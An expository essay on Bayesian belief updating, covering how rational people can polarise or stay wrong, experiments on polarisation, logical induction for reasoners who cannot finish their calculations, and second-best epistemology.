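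If the evidence depends on H alone, or if other factors affect it only through H, the two people must share a likelihood ratio, so their credences move in the same direction. Their credences can move in opposite directions only if some factor affects the evidence by another route, as the source's honesty does for Ada and Ben. Jern and colleagues give the example of two spectators who glance at an unfinished chess game and agree that white is winning. One thinks Smith is playing white and the other thinks Jones is, so they draw opposite conclusions about who is the better player.

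The structures that prevent two people's beliefs from moving apart also prevent them from moving towards each other from opposite sides. If the evidence depends on H alone, it must favour one person's side, so two people who disagree should not always meet in the middle.

Jern and colleagues took the three-variable structures that allow polarisation and assigned their probabilities at random, 20,000 times in each simulation. Polarisation occurred in between 5% and 12% of the trials. It therefore does not require highly unusual probabilities, but these simulations do not show how often it happens in real disputes.

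### Agreement that depends on exact knowledge

"H is true and the source is honest" and "H is false and the source is lying" predict the same reports only because the honest source's 90% accuracy and the liar's 10% add up to 100%. If the liar were right 20% of the time, the second hypothesis would predict that 80% of reports favour H, and enough reports would distinguish this from 90%. This might suggest that lasting division requires such a coincidence.

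Acemoglu and colleagues show that it does not. In the standard model of learning, people know exactly how often each kind of signal occurs under each hypothesis, and they eventually agree. The three economists instead let people be slightly unsure of those frequencies, and assume that nobody rules out any frequency entirely. Everybody then learns the long-run frequency of the signals. What they conclude about H depends on how plausible they thought that frequency was if H is true, compared with how plausible they thought it was if H is false:

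long-run odds on H = prior odds × (density of the observed frequency if H is true ÷ its density if H is false)

Suppose Ada and Ben now both trust a source. Ada thinks it is right 70% of the time and Ben thinks 71%, each to within a tenth of a percentage point. Each gives their own figure a credence of 0.999 and spreads the remaining 0.001 evenly over all accuracies from 0% to 100%. Ada starts with a credence of 1/3 in H, and Ben starts with 2/3. In the long run, 70% of the reports favour H.

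When 70% of the reports say that H is true, Ada becomes practically certain of H, because that is the share she expected if H is true. Ben expected 71% if H is true and 29% if it is false, so after enough reports he concludes that he was wrong about the source. Either H is true and the source is right 70% of the time, or H is false and the source is right 30% of the time. He had considered those two accuracies equally likely, so he returns to his initial probability of 2/3 for H. Before hearing any reports, each was almost sure that they would learn the truth and that the other would not.

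Acemoglu and colleagues prove that for every standard model, some arbitrarily small uncertainty makes agreement break down, though not every small uncertainty does. In their leading family of examples, agreement breaks down if the probability of surprising frequencies falls off slowly, as in a Pareto distribution, and holds if it falls off fast, as in a bell curve.

It seems reasonable that reports in favour of H could eventually make Ben less sure of it. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of a covert weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would be strong evidence of one, but if inspectors found residue in every building in the country, they would start to doubt their instruments. Disagreement of this kind may take a very long time to appear, however. Ada and Ben are both nearly certain of H after 10,000 reports, and Ben changes his mind only somewhere on the way to 100,000.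 Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that people in such a position agree closely for a long time before their views diverge. Few human disputes involve that much evidence of a single kind, so doubts about honesty are probably the more important source of division in practice.

### Can people foresee their own polarisation?

The philosopher Kevin Dorst thinks all these models miss something. Before the first report, Ada thinks the source is equally likely to affirm or deny H. Her credence will move to 0.82 or 0.18, which average to her current 0.5. She and Ben can both foresee that the report will move them apart, because either answer raises one credence and lowers the other. But neither can predict which way their own credence will go, although an outsider who knows what the source is about to say can. *Rational Polarization* explains that this holds for every standard Bayesian model, because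 a rational person's credence must equal their own estimate of what it will rationally be later, a condition called Reflection.

Yet people do seem to foresee which way their opinions will move. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen was choosing between Oxford and Harvard for graduate school, and had no opinion about a technical distinction that most students at Oxford accepted and most at Harvard did not. Cohen could have predicted his later opinion from his choice of school, even though that choice was no evidence about the distinction.

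Dorst argues that such drift can be rational when evidence is ambiguous, meaning that it is hard to know how one should respond to it. Suppose you have a few seconds to decide whether an English word fits P_A_ET, and the chance that a string of this sort has a solution is one half. If you think of "planet", you know that your credence should be 1. If nothing comes to mind, there may be no word, or you may have missed an easy one, so your credence should fall only a little below one half. On average, then, your credence rises slightly. If your average credence that a string has a solution rises from 50% to 60% across 100 independent strings, your credence that more than half of them have one rises from 46% to at least 97%. On this account, each search was still worth making, because you could expect it to make you more accurate about that string.

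Political argument could work the same way. In MIT News' *How do reasonable people disagree?*, Dorst says finding a flaw in a study gives clear evidence against it, while failing to find one can leave a reader unsure what to think. If people find flaws more easily in studies they disagree with, their opinions will shift towards their own side.

The LessWrong essay *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* discusses a standard Bayesian reply, that you can always tell whether you have found a word and should update on that. If half of all strings have a solution and you find half of those solutions, you will find a word for a quarter of all strings. A third of the remaining strings have a solution, so your credence should fall to 1/3 when you don't find a word. Your average credence is then 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.5, so the drift disappears. Someone who stayed at 45% after every failed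 search would be making an error that could be measured by checking their answers.

Dorst rejects the assumption behind this calculation that rational people are always sure whether they have responded rationally. The standard answer looks better to me for word puzzles than for politics, because a player who gets feedback can learn their own success rate, while a newspaper reader is not told how many flaws they overlooked. Even so, being unsure of one's success rate does not obviously justify violating Reflection, since a Bayesian can assign credences to success rates too. Dorst also concedes, writing for Phenomenal World, that he cannot establish that people's real tendencies are rational, only that they could be.

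### Giving up on the better option

A single reasoner can also stay wrong. Suppose a known option pays off half the time. A new option pays off either 60% or 40% of the time, and the reasoner assigns a probability of 0.55 to the 60% rate. The reasoner's estimate of the new option's chance of paying off is then 0.55 × 0.6 + 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.51, so a reasoner who cares only about the next payoff will try it.

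If the new option fails on the first try, the reasoner's credence that it pays off 60% of the time drops to 0.45, and its expected chance of a payoff drops to 0.49. The reasoner then goes back to the known option, which reveals nothing about the new one, so the credence stays at 0.45 for good. If the new option is actually better, the reasoner still abandons it after the first try with probability 0.4. The reasoner can also abandon it later, when failures first outnumber successes, and the total probability of abandoning it is two thirds.

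Patience helps, because a reasoner who cares about later payoffs has a reason to tolerate a few more failures. The discount factor measures patience. A factor of 0.9 means that a payoff one round later counts for 90% as much. The best policy in this example is to give up once failures exceed successes by a certain margin.

| Discount factor | Margin at which the reasoner gives up | Chance of abandoning the better option |
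|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 3 | 30% |
| 0.99 | 6 | 9% |
| 0.999 | 11 | 1% |

The chance gets small but stays above zero for any discount factor below 1. It would be odd to call this a failure to reason well, since at each step the reasoner has the correct credence and makes the best choice given its goals. The reasoner stops investigating because the expected benefit of learning more is too small to justify what it would have to give up.

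### Choices that stop producing information

With two options, patience makes a lasting error unlikely. When the options form a continuous range, the result is much less comforting. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, study a firm that chooses an advertising budget x and observes its sales y:

y = α + βx + noise

Here α is what the firm would sell without advertising, and β is how much each unit of advertising adds to sales. Unlike the firm with two false models of its customers, this firm has a correct model, and its prior gives some weight to every pair of values. Suppose α and β are both 1, and x units of advertising cost x²/2. The firm would then do best to buy 1 unit. But if it thinks that α is 1.25 and β is 0.5, it will buy 0.5 units and expect sales of 1.25 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.5. Actual sales will average 1 + 1 × 0.5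 = 1.5, just as the firm expects. It therefore sees nothing surprising, although it overestimates what it would sell without advertising, underestimates the effect of advertising, and earns about 8% less than it could.

To discover the mistake, the firm would have to vary its budget. The information it gains about β in any period grows with the square of the gap between the current budget and the average of past ones, so a gap one tenth the size yields one hundredth as much information. If the firm adjusts its budget smoothly as its beliefs change, a small revision to its beliefs leads to a small change in the budget, which yields hardly any information, so the next revision is smaller still. Kaji and colleagues prove that under fairly mild conditions the firm's estimate of β settles on a wrong value with probability 1, for almost every true pair of values. They suggest that the result covers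 automated systems, including AI agents that repeatedly make the same business decision, because these usually maximise the current period's payoff.

*Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) shows that even a firm that values information ends up with a wrong estimate, for any discount factor below 1. The firm experiments, but as its beliefs become more precise, the value of a further experiment shrinks too fast for it to keep varying its budget. The firm knows at the outset that its final estimate will be wrong. This is consistent with Reflection because the firm does not know in which direction the estimate will be wrong.

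Only an infinitely patient firm can both learn β exactly and follow an optimal policy, because it can space its experiments so far apart that their long-run average cost is zero.

"Wrong" here means only "not exactly right", and the general theorem does not give the size of the error. In simulations of the advertising case with a true β of 1 and a discount factor of 0.6, Kaji and colleagues started firms at estimates of 0.5 and 1.5. After 1,000 periods the median estimates were 0.53 and 1.36. These errors are large, but the firms started close to these estimates and were already fairly confident. The model also leaves out competitors, outside data and accidental changes in the budget, any of which could supply the missing variation.

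### Learning from predecessors

People often learn from others' earlier choices, but they may see only some of them. A website may show purchases but not visitors who left without buying. In *Social Learning with Selective Sampling*, Zhao (2026) asks when a line of Bayesian reasoners can still find the truth if some choices are hidden. Each person receives a private clue, sees some earlier choices and picks an option. Zhao assumes that private clues are occasionally strong enough to overturn any belief, so people do not copy one another forever.

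If people know how likely each kind of choice is to be displayed, they can correct for the selection. In the simplest case, each person sees the previous person's choice if it was option 1 and an empty screen if it was option 0. The viewer can infer a choice of 0 from the empty screen, so no information is lost, and in the long run almost everybody chooses correctly.

Now suppose the display fails one time in a hundred and nobody knows this. When it fails to show that someone chose 1, the next person takes the empty screen as proof of a 0. Late in the line, people think their predecessors were almost certainly right, so this person will probably choose 0 as well, which leaves the next screen empty too. Only a very strong private clue could break the run, and the further down the line a person is, the stronger the clue has to be. Even if 1 is the right answer, nearly everybody eventually chooses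 0.

Zhao proves that an arbitrarily small error about the display rates can stop a group from learning, even when the group could have learned if it had known the true rates. The proof constructs particular rates for which this happens, and does not show that every small error prevents learning. Groups of scientists who share their results can also go wrong, though how easily depends heavily on the details of the model.

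### Do people polarise on shared evidence?

The most cited evidence is an experiment published in 1979 by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper. They gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it does not. Afterwards, the supporters said they believed more strongly that it deters crime, and the opponents said they believed this less than before.

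Jern and colleagues point out that the original report gave no measure of how much participants varied, so its finer details are hard to judge. Participants also rated their own change of mind on a scale from −8 to +8. Someone who has just found fault with an opposing study might report a change that would not show up in a comparison of their beliefs before and after.

Later experiments with similar designs had more mixed results. When Akiva Liberman and Shelly Chaiken showed people conflicting studies on coffee and disease, those who did not drink coffee became more convinced of the danger, but heavy drinkers did not change their views. Geoffrey Munro and Peter Ditto found that general attitudes towards homosexuals diverged after mixed evidence, but factual beliefs did not. In a study of theories about the Kennedy assassination, and in another covering eight political issues, only people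 with strong initial views diverged. So people do seem to move in opposite directions on shared evidence, but this is far from the usual response even in experiments designed to produce it.

Outside such experiments, people often become less divided. *A New Foundation for Belief Updating?* (Haydar, 2025) cites work from the 2016 American election in which people who met opposing views on Facebook became less polarised, and research on organised public deliberation in which opinions changed as people became better informed. Participants did not all see the same evidence, so these results do not directly test the death-penalty finding, but they suggest that the finding is a poor guide to how people usually respond to opposing views.

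The polarisation that does occur may or may not be Bayesian. Jern and colleagues offer two models of the 1979 experiment. In one, a supporter has a credence of 0.8 that the death penalty deters crime, but only 0.2 that most experts think so. A study gets the right answer 90% of the time if the experts are right, but bias makes it no better than a coin toss if they are wrong. Two conflicting studies therefore suggest that the experts are wrong. Since the supporter thinks most experts probably reject deterrence, her credence in it rises to 0.88. The same studies lower the credence of an opponent with the opposite views from 0.2 to 0.12.

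Mandelbaum (2018), in *Troubles with Bayesianism*, finds these priors hard to believe, because people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them. If the supporter's credence that the experts agree with her is 0.8 instead of 0.2, the same two studies lower her credence in deterrence from 0.8 to 0.69, and the polarisation disappears.

The other model avoids this problem. In it, the effect of the death penalty can have any of four strengths, and one study reports the weakest while the other reports the strongest. A supporter who thought the strongest effect six times as likely as the weakest will dismiss the unwelcome study as a fluke, and her credence that the penalty works will rise from 0.8 to 0.85. Lord, Ross and Lepper thought it reasonable to be more sceptical of a surprising study, but a mistake to use the study that survives this scrutiny to strengthen the belief that prompted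 it. In this model, Bayes' rule requires the supporter to strengthen her belief in this way.

Jern and colleagues do not claim that either model describes what participants were thinking. To test whether people can reason in this way, they ran an experiment with 417 people and four fictional diseases in two classes. Participants saw a chart of how frequent each disease was, then two conflicting test results. For some, the chart implied that one result was probably spurious and that they should become more confident about the class of disease, while for others it implied that they should become less confident.

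Some people shifted in the predicted directions, but many did not. Among those asked which test was more likely to be accurate, 43% became more confident when they should have, compared with 22% in a control group. Without that prompt, the most common response in the same condition was to become less confident. Participants had no stake in a fictional disease, so motivated reasoning cannot easily explain the pattern. For the same reason, though, the experiment provides little evidence about why supporters of the death penalty shifted their views as they did.

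Mandelbaum thinks a different experiment proves the Bayesians wrong. In 1975 Daniel Batson had people read an article reporting that the New Testament's writers had admitted, in newly found letters, that Jesus was not the son of God. Believers who thought the article was false did not change their minds. Believers who accepted it as true became more convinced that Jesus was the son of God. According to Mandelbaum, no choice of priors can produce this result. He attributes it to a "psychological immune system", which protects beliefs that matter to a person's sense of self.

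Jern and colleagues also model this case. In their model, Christians expect their faith to come under attack if it is true, so an attack confirms it. Their numbers raise a believer's credence from 0.82 to 0.87. This makes good sense for someone who thinks the letters are forgeries, but it fits much less well for someone who accepts them as genuine, because the model includes only the fact of an attack and not what the letters say. On this narrow point Mandelbaum has the stronger argument, if the people who said they accepted the article really did.

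The immune system would also explain why only people with strong views diverged in some studies, which Jern and colleagues admit their models do not explain. This gap may be smaller than it looks. In the model with biased experts, a supporter who starts at 0.55 and has a credence of 0.45 that the experts will agree moves only to 0.57, a change that an experiment of ordinary size could easily miss.

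Haydar replies that Mandelbaum describes the immune system too loosely to predict when it will act, since people often revise both trivial and cherished beliefs. He proposes instead that people consult only a sample of the evidence they remember, and that familiar evidence is over-represented in that sample. This could explain why a belief doesn't change. It is less clear why reading an article against a belief should strengthen it, unless the article brings old counterarguments to mind.

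He also cites experiments in which partisans gave more moderate answers to factual questions about politics when researchers offered them small payments for correct ones. Some of what people report in polarisation studies may therefore be group loyalty rather than belief. If so, neither Bayes' rule nor an immune system for beliefs is needed to explain it. John Bullock concludes from formal models that disagreement among partisans is never clear evidence of bias. That is true of the disagreement alone, but researchers could learn more by also asking people how far they trust the source and what they think the experts believe. The Bayesian models predict which way each person's view should then shift. Changing those background beliefs should change the direction of the shift, but it would not remove a threat to someone's identity.

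## What changes when a reasoner cannot do all the calculation?

The reasoners in the last two sections made false assumptions, distrusted their sources or stopped experimenting, but they never miscalculated or ran out of time, as real reasoners do. This is a problem for the theory as well as for the reasoner, because the laws of probability do not cover someone who has not finished thinking.

Take the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Someone who has not worked out the digit might sensibly have a credence of 0.1 in this claim, since there are ten possible digits. A coherent reasoner cannot. Let T be any claim that has a proof in arithmetic. The derivation takes two lines:

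if A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B)

"1 + 1 = 2" implies T, so 1 = P(1 + 1 = 2) ≤ P(T)

If the digit is a 7, a coherent reasoner must therefore be certain that it is. If it isn't, the same argument applied to the denial requires a credence of 0. A credence of 0.1 is wrong either way, and the person would have to do the calculation to know whether 0 or 1 is right. This is why coherence requires logical omniscience, which is certainty in every logical truth.

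The digit example comes from *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which traces the problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. The betting argument for coherence has the same flaw. A bookmaker who knows that the digit is a 7 can buy a ticket from the reasoner for 10 cents that pays $1 if the digit is a 7, and be sure of winning 90 cents. So a reasoner can avoid every sure loss only by knowing every logical fact that a bookmaker might know.

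Bayes' rule covers what a reasoner learns from observation, but people also change their minds by thinking. Astronomers had known about an oddity in Mercury's orbit for decades when Einstein found that general relativity explained it. They took this as strong evidence for the theory, although nobody had observed anything new. A perfect Bayesian would already have compared the orbit with every possible theory, including those no one had thought of yet, so it would have had nothing to update on.

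An obvious repair is to require P(A) ≤ P(B) only after somebody has proved that A implies B. This permits the credence of 0.1, but it also permits 0.9, so it doesn't determine what the reasoner should believe before the proof.

### Sums that are too long

Logical omniscience is a problem for reasoning about ordinary facts as well as mathematics. Researchers often represent a problem as a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which facts influence which and gives the probability of each fact given those that directly influence it. Suppose thirty fair coin tosses settle thirty yes-or-no facts, and an alarm sounds if and only if the results meet every condition on a list. One condition might be "the first is yes, or the fourth is no, or the ninth is yes". The reasoner must work out the probability that the alarm sounds.

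The probability is above zero only if some combination of answers meets every condition at once, so anyone who can calculate it can also say whether such a combination exists. Computer scientists call this problem satisfiability. Nobody has found a method that solves it quickly in every case, and such a method would also quickly solve thousands of other problems, including some in scheduling and circuit design. In 1990 Gregory Cooper used an argument of this kind to prove that exact inference in Bayesian networks is "NP-hard", meaning at least as hard as these problems.

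Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that a rough answer is no easier to get in the worst case. Suppose an electrical fault can also set off the alarm, with a probability of one in a trillion, and the alarm sounds. If even one of the billion or so combinations meets the conditions, the coins are over 900 times as likely as the fault to have set it off, and the reasoner's credence that they did should be above 0.998. If no combination does, that credence should be 0. An estimate within 0.4 of the correct credence would therefore distinguish the two cases and solve the puzzle.

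These theorems are about the hardest cases. If thirty symptoms are independent of one another given the disease, a doctor needs only to multiply thirty likelihood ratios. Simulation often works too. Before the alarm sounds, 10,000 simulated runs will usually give the probability of any event in the network to within about one percentage point. After it sounds, only the runs in which it sounded are relevant, and that may be only one run in a billion.

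Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij argued in *Bayesian Intractability Is Not an Ailment That Approximation Can Cure* (2011) that psychologists cannot just propose that the mind approximates Bayesian inference, because approximation can be intractable too. Psychologists also have to say which features make everyday problems manageable, such as having few connections between facts, and then check that everyday problems have those features.

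Success on small problems is therefore weak evidence of success on large ones. A reasoner who checks every combination can handle three yes-or-no questions perfectly, since they have only eight combinations, but cannot handle sixty, which have more than a billion billion. Sixty questions require a different method, which may fail in ways that never appeared with three. Errors on small problems are also an unreliable guide to errors on large ones. The calculation for Edwards's two urns is short, so intractability cannot directly explain why people answer 75%. They may be using a shortcut that works well in larger problems, where it could produce quite different errors or hardly any.

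### A market in unproved claims

Garrabrant and his colleagues tried to build the limit on calculation into the theory. They treat credences as prices. A share in a claim is worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise, so a credence of 0.1 means the reasoner will buy or sell shares at 10 cents. Prices change once a day, while a slow "deductive process" publishes theorems. By day n, for example, it might have published every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

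Traders are programs for making money from the reasoner's mistakes. Each one uses all the prices so far to choose what to buy and sell. It has to be efficient, meaning that the time it takes to choose its trades on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

The theory also needs a way to value shares in claims that nobody has settled. Garrabrant and colleagues consider every way of labelling claims true or false that respects the theorems published so far and the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". Each labelling gives the trader's holdings a value. A trader exploits the market if these values, over all days and all the labellings still open on each day, have a lower bound but no upper bound, so that the trader risks a limited amount and can gain without limit. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market.

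Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share every day. If the theorem appears on day 20, the trader has risked at most $10 by then. From that day, every share is certain to be worth $1 and the trader gains another 50 cents a day forever, so the reasoner violates the criterion.

A trader can also profit from claims that have no proof either way. Sometimes there is a proof that at least one of two claims is true, but no proof of either. If their shares cost 20 and 30 cents, a trader can buy ten of each for $5 and be sure that they are worth at least $10. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that valuing shares by the labellings lets a claim with no proof keep a credence above zero, and makes credences in a claim and its denial sum to 1. If shares paid out only when a proof appeared, their prices would instead measure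 whether a claim is provable.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for any deductive process there is an algorithm that satisfies the criterion. They also prove that the criterion has many consequences. For example, each price converges, because otherwise a trader could repeatedly buy low and sell high, and the limiting prices are coherent.

A reasoner who gave every claim a credence of 0 until its proof appeared would eventually be certain of every theorem, so eventual certainty is not very impressive. The more interesting results are about timing. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but takes longer and longer to run, and there is no general proof that it never outputs anything else. The claim that its nth output is 0, 1 or 2 is easy to write down, but confirming it could take centuries. The reasoner nevertheless comes to price a share that pays $1 if the nth claim is true at close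 to $1 by day n. If the price fell below 95 cents infinitely often, a trader could keep buying and make at least 5 cents each time. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who might come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

They also give the sensible answer about π. If no efficient method can predict its distant digits, the reasoner's credence that the nth digit is a 7 approaches 0.1 as n grows. A credence of 0.9 would be exploitable, because a trader could sell shares at that price and profit nine times out of ten.

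### Why nobody can use it

The algorithm has traders bet against a market maker. Each day it combines a growing number of traders into one firm, limits how much each can lose, and gives less weight to traders further down the list. It then looks for prices at which the firm can gain at most 50 cents from its trades on day 1, 25 cents on day 2, and half the previous day's amount on each later day, whatever turns out to be true. The firm therefore never gains more than $1 in total. If any efficient trader could exploit the market, the firm could too, so this limit means that no efficient trader can.

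Suitable prices exist because traders must respond smoothly to prices. If a trader would buy at 40 cents and sell at 60, there is some price in between at which it does neither. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling, one could profit at every price from a claim such as "the price of this claim is below 50 cents" by buying below 50 cents and selling at 50 or above.

Finding the prices takes the most computation. The algorithm tries candidates one after another and checks each against every way of labelling the traded claims true or false. With thirty claims there are over a billion labellings, so the reasoner faces the same rapid growth in cases as in the network with the alarm. Only the traders have to be efficient, and the reasoner who resists them all needs far more computing power than any of them. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting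 but ultimately impractical", and add that the algorithm does not determine which questions are worth thinking about.

Their guarantees also hold only eventually. A market could set absurd prices for its first million days and still satisfy the criterion, because no trader can make an unlimited profit in a limited time. We therefore cannot use the criterion to judge whether a particular person's credence is reasonable today. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) also concede in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter version of the work, that the way their algorithm updates is not very transparent. The algorithm offers nothing as simple as a likelihood ratio for a single step of thought.

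Some of the limits apply to any algorithm. Ideally, a reasoner would approach certainty in a true general claim as it checks more of the cases, but no computable method can do this for every such claim and also be coherent in the limit.

Skipper and Bjerring (2022), in *Bayesianism for Non-ideal Agents*, instead count steps of inference. If B follows from A in n steps, a person with a credence of 0.8 in A can reach a credence of at least 0.8 in B by taking those steps. Likewise, a person can become certain of a theorem by taking the n steps of its proof. Someone who can manage only five steps is therefore not irrational for doubting a theorem whose shortest proof has a thousand.

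This model guarantees results after a definite amount of work, which logical induction does not. But its guarantees concern what a person can infer, and they do not favour a probability of 0.1 over 0.9 that an uncalculated digit of π has a particular value. Logical induction does favour 0.1, but sets no limit on how long the reasoner can take to reach it. Neither theory determines what someone with only an hour to calculate should believe when the hour is up.

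### Two errors that cancel

When full rationality is out of reach, correcting an error can make a person's beliefs worse. This is one difficulty with trying to get as close to full rationality as possible, which seems the natural aim.

Suppose the prior odds on a hypothesis are even and a report with a likelihood ratio of 9 supports it. The correct credence is 0.9. A reader sees the report in two newspapers and counts it twice, not realizing it is the same report. She also underweights evidence, as people often do in urn experiments, and treats a likelihood ratio of 9 as 3, its square root. The two errors cancel, so her odds are 3 × 3, or 9 to 1, and her credence is the correct 0.9.

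| How the reader treats the report | Odds | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| Counts it once, at full weight | 9 to 1 | 0.90 |
| Counts it twice, at the square root each time | 9 to 1 | 0.90 |
| Counts it once, at the square root | 3 to 1 | 0.75 |
| Counts it twice, at full weight | 81 to 1 | 0.99 |

Her credence falls to 0.75 if a friend points out only that the two stories are the same, and rises to about 0.99 if a statistics course corrects only her underweighting, so she needs both corrections together.

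The example depends on the two errors matching exactly in size. If she underweights evidence only slightly, raising the likelihood ratio to the power 0.8 instead of 0.5, counting the report twice brings her to 0.97. Correcting only the double counting then brings her to 0.85, slightly closer to 0.9, while correcting only the underweighting still takes her to 0.99. Removing one error helps when the remaining error is smaller than the net error the two produced together, and someone has to measure both to know whether it is.

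The reader's accuracy also depends on the report being duplicated. When only one newspaper carries a report of the same strength, she arrives at 0.75, because she no longer makes the second mistake that corrected the first. She would pass a test that used only duplicated reports, although her judgement would be poor in almost every other case.

### The second best

The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed more generally in 1956 that when one condition for the best outcome cannot be met, it may be a mistake to keep satisfying the others. In *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be* (2024), Daoust asks when this applies to belief.

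Much depends on what it means to approximate an ideal. In one of Daoust's examples, the ideal party has 100 guests and cake for 100. If nobody comes, it would be silly to bake the cake just because the ideal party has one. It seems more sensible to preserve the relationship of one piece per guest and bake nothing. But the theory of the second best shows that preserving the ideal relationships can also be a mistake.

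Suppose a man cannot shake off a credence of 0.6 in rain, although he knows that the chance is 0.5. His credence in no rain should be 0.5 to match the known chance, but 0.4 to be coherent, since his two credences should sum to 1. If we measure his irrationality by the sum of his squared departures from these requirements, the best credence is 0.45, which violates both. Daoust cites a similar conclusion by the philosopher Julia Staffel, that thinkers who cannot follow one principle of rationality may have to violate others to be as rational as they can. The best credence depends on the measure, however. If we added the departures without squaring them, every credence from 0.4 to 0.5 would be equally good.

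Daoust's own example follows the economists' mathematics more closely. Anna has credences in A, B and not-B. She knows that A and B are independent and that the chance of both being true is 0.5. Her irrationality is the sum of two squares, one for how far the product of her credences in A and B is from 0.5, and one for how far her credences in B and not-B are from summing to 1. A constraint ties the three credences together, but she can still satisfy both requirements, with credences of 0.772, 0.648 and 0.352. At this point two equations hold between her credences. Daoust then adds a second constraint that makes one of the equations impossible to satisfy. Anna's best credences are now 0.892, 0.701 and 0.235, which violate the other equation as well.

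The result needs a goal that depends on at least three continuous quantities, an initial constraint on them, and some interaction that prevents Anna from choosing the best value of each separately. Daoust picked the constraints to illustrate the theorem, and it is hard to think of anything in a person's psychology that would produce the second. More importantly for a reasoner short of time, the constraints limit which credences Anna can have, not how much reasoning she can do. Daoust concedes in a note that the theory may not suit anyone interested in limited mental resources.

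Imperfect reasoning may suit groups better. If the evidence favours one theory over another by 0.51 to 0.49 and every scientist works on the more probable theory, nobody will find out whether the other one works. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that the community would do better if some of its members assessed the evidence less accurately, unless they had some other reason to divide up the work.

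### Compensating for mistakes

DiPaolo (2019), in *Second best epistemology*, draws a less mathematical distinction, between norms of perfection, which describe how a perfect reasoner behaves, and norms of compensation, which describe how imperfect reasoners should allow for their imperfections. Schwarz, in *DiPaolo on second best epistemology*, illustrates it with a restaurant bill. Someone who never makes mistakes would waste time by checking the division. But suppose a diner gets one sum in ten wrong, and his wrong answers are spread equally over ten possible totals. If he does the sum twice, independently, and gets the same answer, the chance that it is wrong falls to about one in 800. Checking makes him more reliable but no more like a perfect calculator, who would not check.

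DiPaolo applies this to disagreement. Two people study the same evidence, and one becomes confident that a defendant is guilty while the other becomes confident that the defendant is innocent. A perfect reasoner who had assessed the evidence correctly would stay just as confident, but someone who sometimes misjudges evidence should treat the disagreement as a sign of a possible mistake and become less confident.

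Schwarz agrees with much of this but doubts that DiPaolo has identified when compensation is appropriate. A tendency to break the ideal norms cannot be enough to justify it, since some people break them only because they do not try to follow them. It is also unclear whether a person should allow for the mistakes they are likely to make or for those they have reason to expect. These can differ, because someone may have good evidence of an error they did not make.

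Compensation also makes it harder to say how far a person is from the ideal. Daoust argues in *The Comparison Problem for Approximating Epistemic Ideals* that we should compare a person's credences with those of a perfect reasoner who has the same evidence. But the diner's evidence includes the fact that he gets one sum in ten wrong. No perfect reasoner could know that about themselves, so we have no suitable reasoner to compare him with. This problem affects only credences that depend on such knowledge. We can still ask whether his credences sum to 1.

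### Moving towards coherence

The best case for approximating the ideal comes from Staffel and Glauber De Bona's work on coherence. They measure a person's incoherence by the distance from their credences to the nearest coherent ones. Suppose Joshua has a credence of 0.2 that a coin will land heads and 0.2 that it will land tails. With squared distance, the nearest coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5. We can measure his inaccuracy by the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between his credences and the truth, which is 1 for the side that comes up and 0 for the other.

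| Credences in heads and tails | Inaccuracy, whichever side comes up | Sure loss per dollar staked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 and 0.20 | 0.680 | $0.30 |
| 0.35 and 0.35 | 0.545 | $0.15 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.500 | $0.00 |

Suppose a reasoner has a credence of 20% in heads and 20% in tails, and sells a ticket on each at prices that match his credences. If the winning ticket pays $1, he takes in 40 cents and pays out $1, so he loses 60 cents. Moving his credences halfway to coherence cuts the loss to 30 cents and makes him more accurate however the coin lands.

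De Bona and Staffel prove that moving incoherent credences straight towards the nearest coherent ones always increases accuracy, whatever the truth is, and that some way of reducing incoherence both increases accuracy and reduces exposure to sure losses. The proof assumes that the measure of a person's total inaccuracy is a sum over individual claims, changes smoothly, and is convex, a condition on its shape that some philosophers reject. It also assumes that coherent people expect their own credences to be the most accurate.

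The theorem does not imply that more coherent people are always more accurate. Someone with coherent credences of 0.99 that the moon is hollow and 0.01 that it isn't is less accurate than someone with incoherent credences of 0.1 and 0.8. The theorem also doesn't help the newspaper reader, because her credences are coherent at 0.75, 0.9 and 0.99 if she always adjusts her credence in the opposite hypothesis to match.

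A reasoner short of time also has to find the path. This is easy for Joshua, but in larger problems it requires the calculation that the reasoner cannot do. In the network with thirty coins, a credence of one in a billion that the alarm will sound is coherent only if some combination of answers meets all the conditions. The reasoner would have to solve the puzzle just to find out whether that credence is coherent.

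In *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, Konek objects that avoiding sure losses is a poor measure of how well credences guide action. Suppose Joshua knows that the coin lands heads only 20% of the time, so his credence of 0.2 in heads is exactly right and only his credence in tails is wrong. He can choose between a safe bet that pays $3 on heads and $4 on tails, worth $3.80 on average, and a risky bet that loses $1 on heads and pays $6 on tails, worth $4.60. If he decides by his credence in heads, he takes the risky bet as long as that credence is below one third. Changing both credences to 0.5 would eliminate his sure losses but make him switch to the worse bet.

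He would do better to keep his credence in heads and raise his credence in tails. Credences of 0.2 in heads and 0.5 in tails leave him with the same sure loss as 0.35 in each, but an expected inaccuracy of 0.41 instead of 0.545. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees that one path leads to improvement but not that it is the best path. As Konek acknowledges, Staffel recommended moving towards the nearest coherent credences only to people with no better information.

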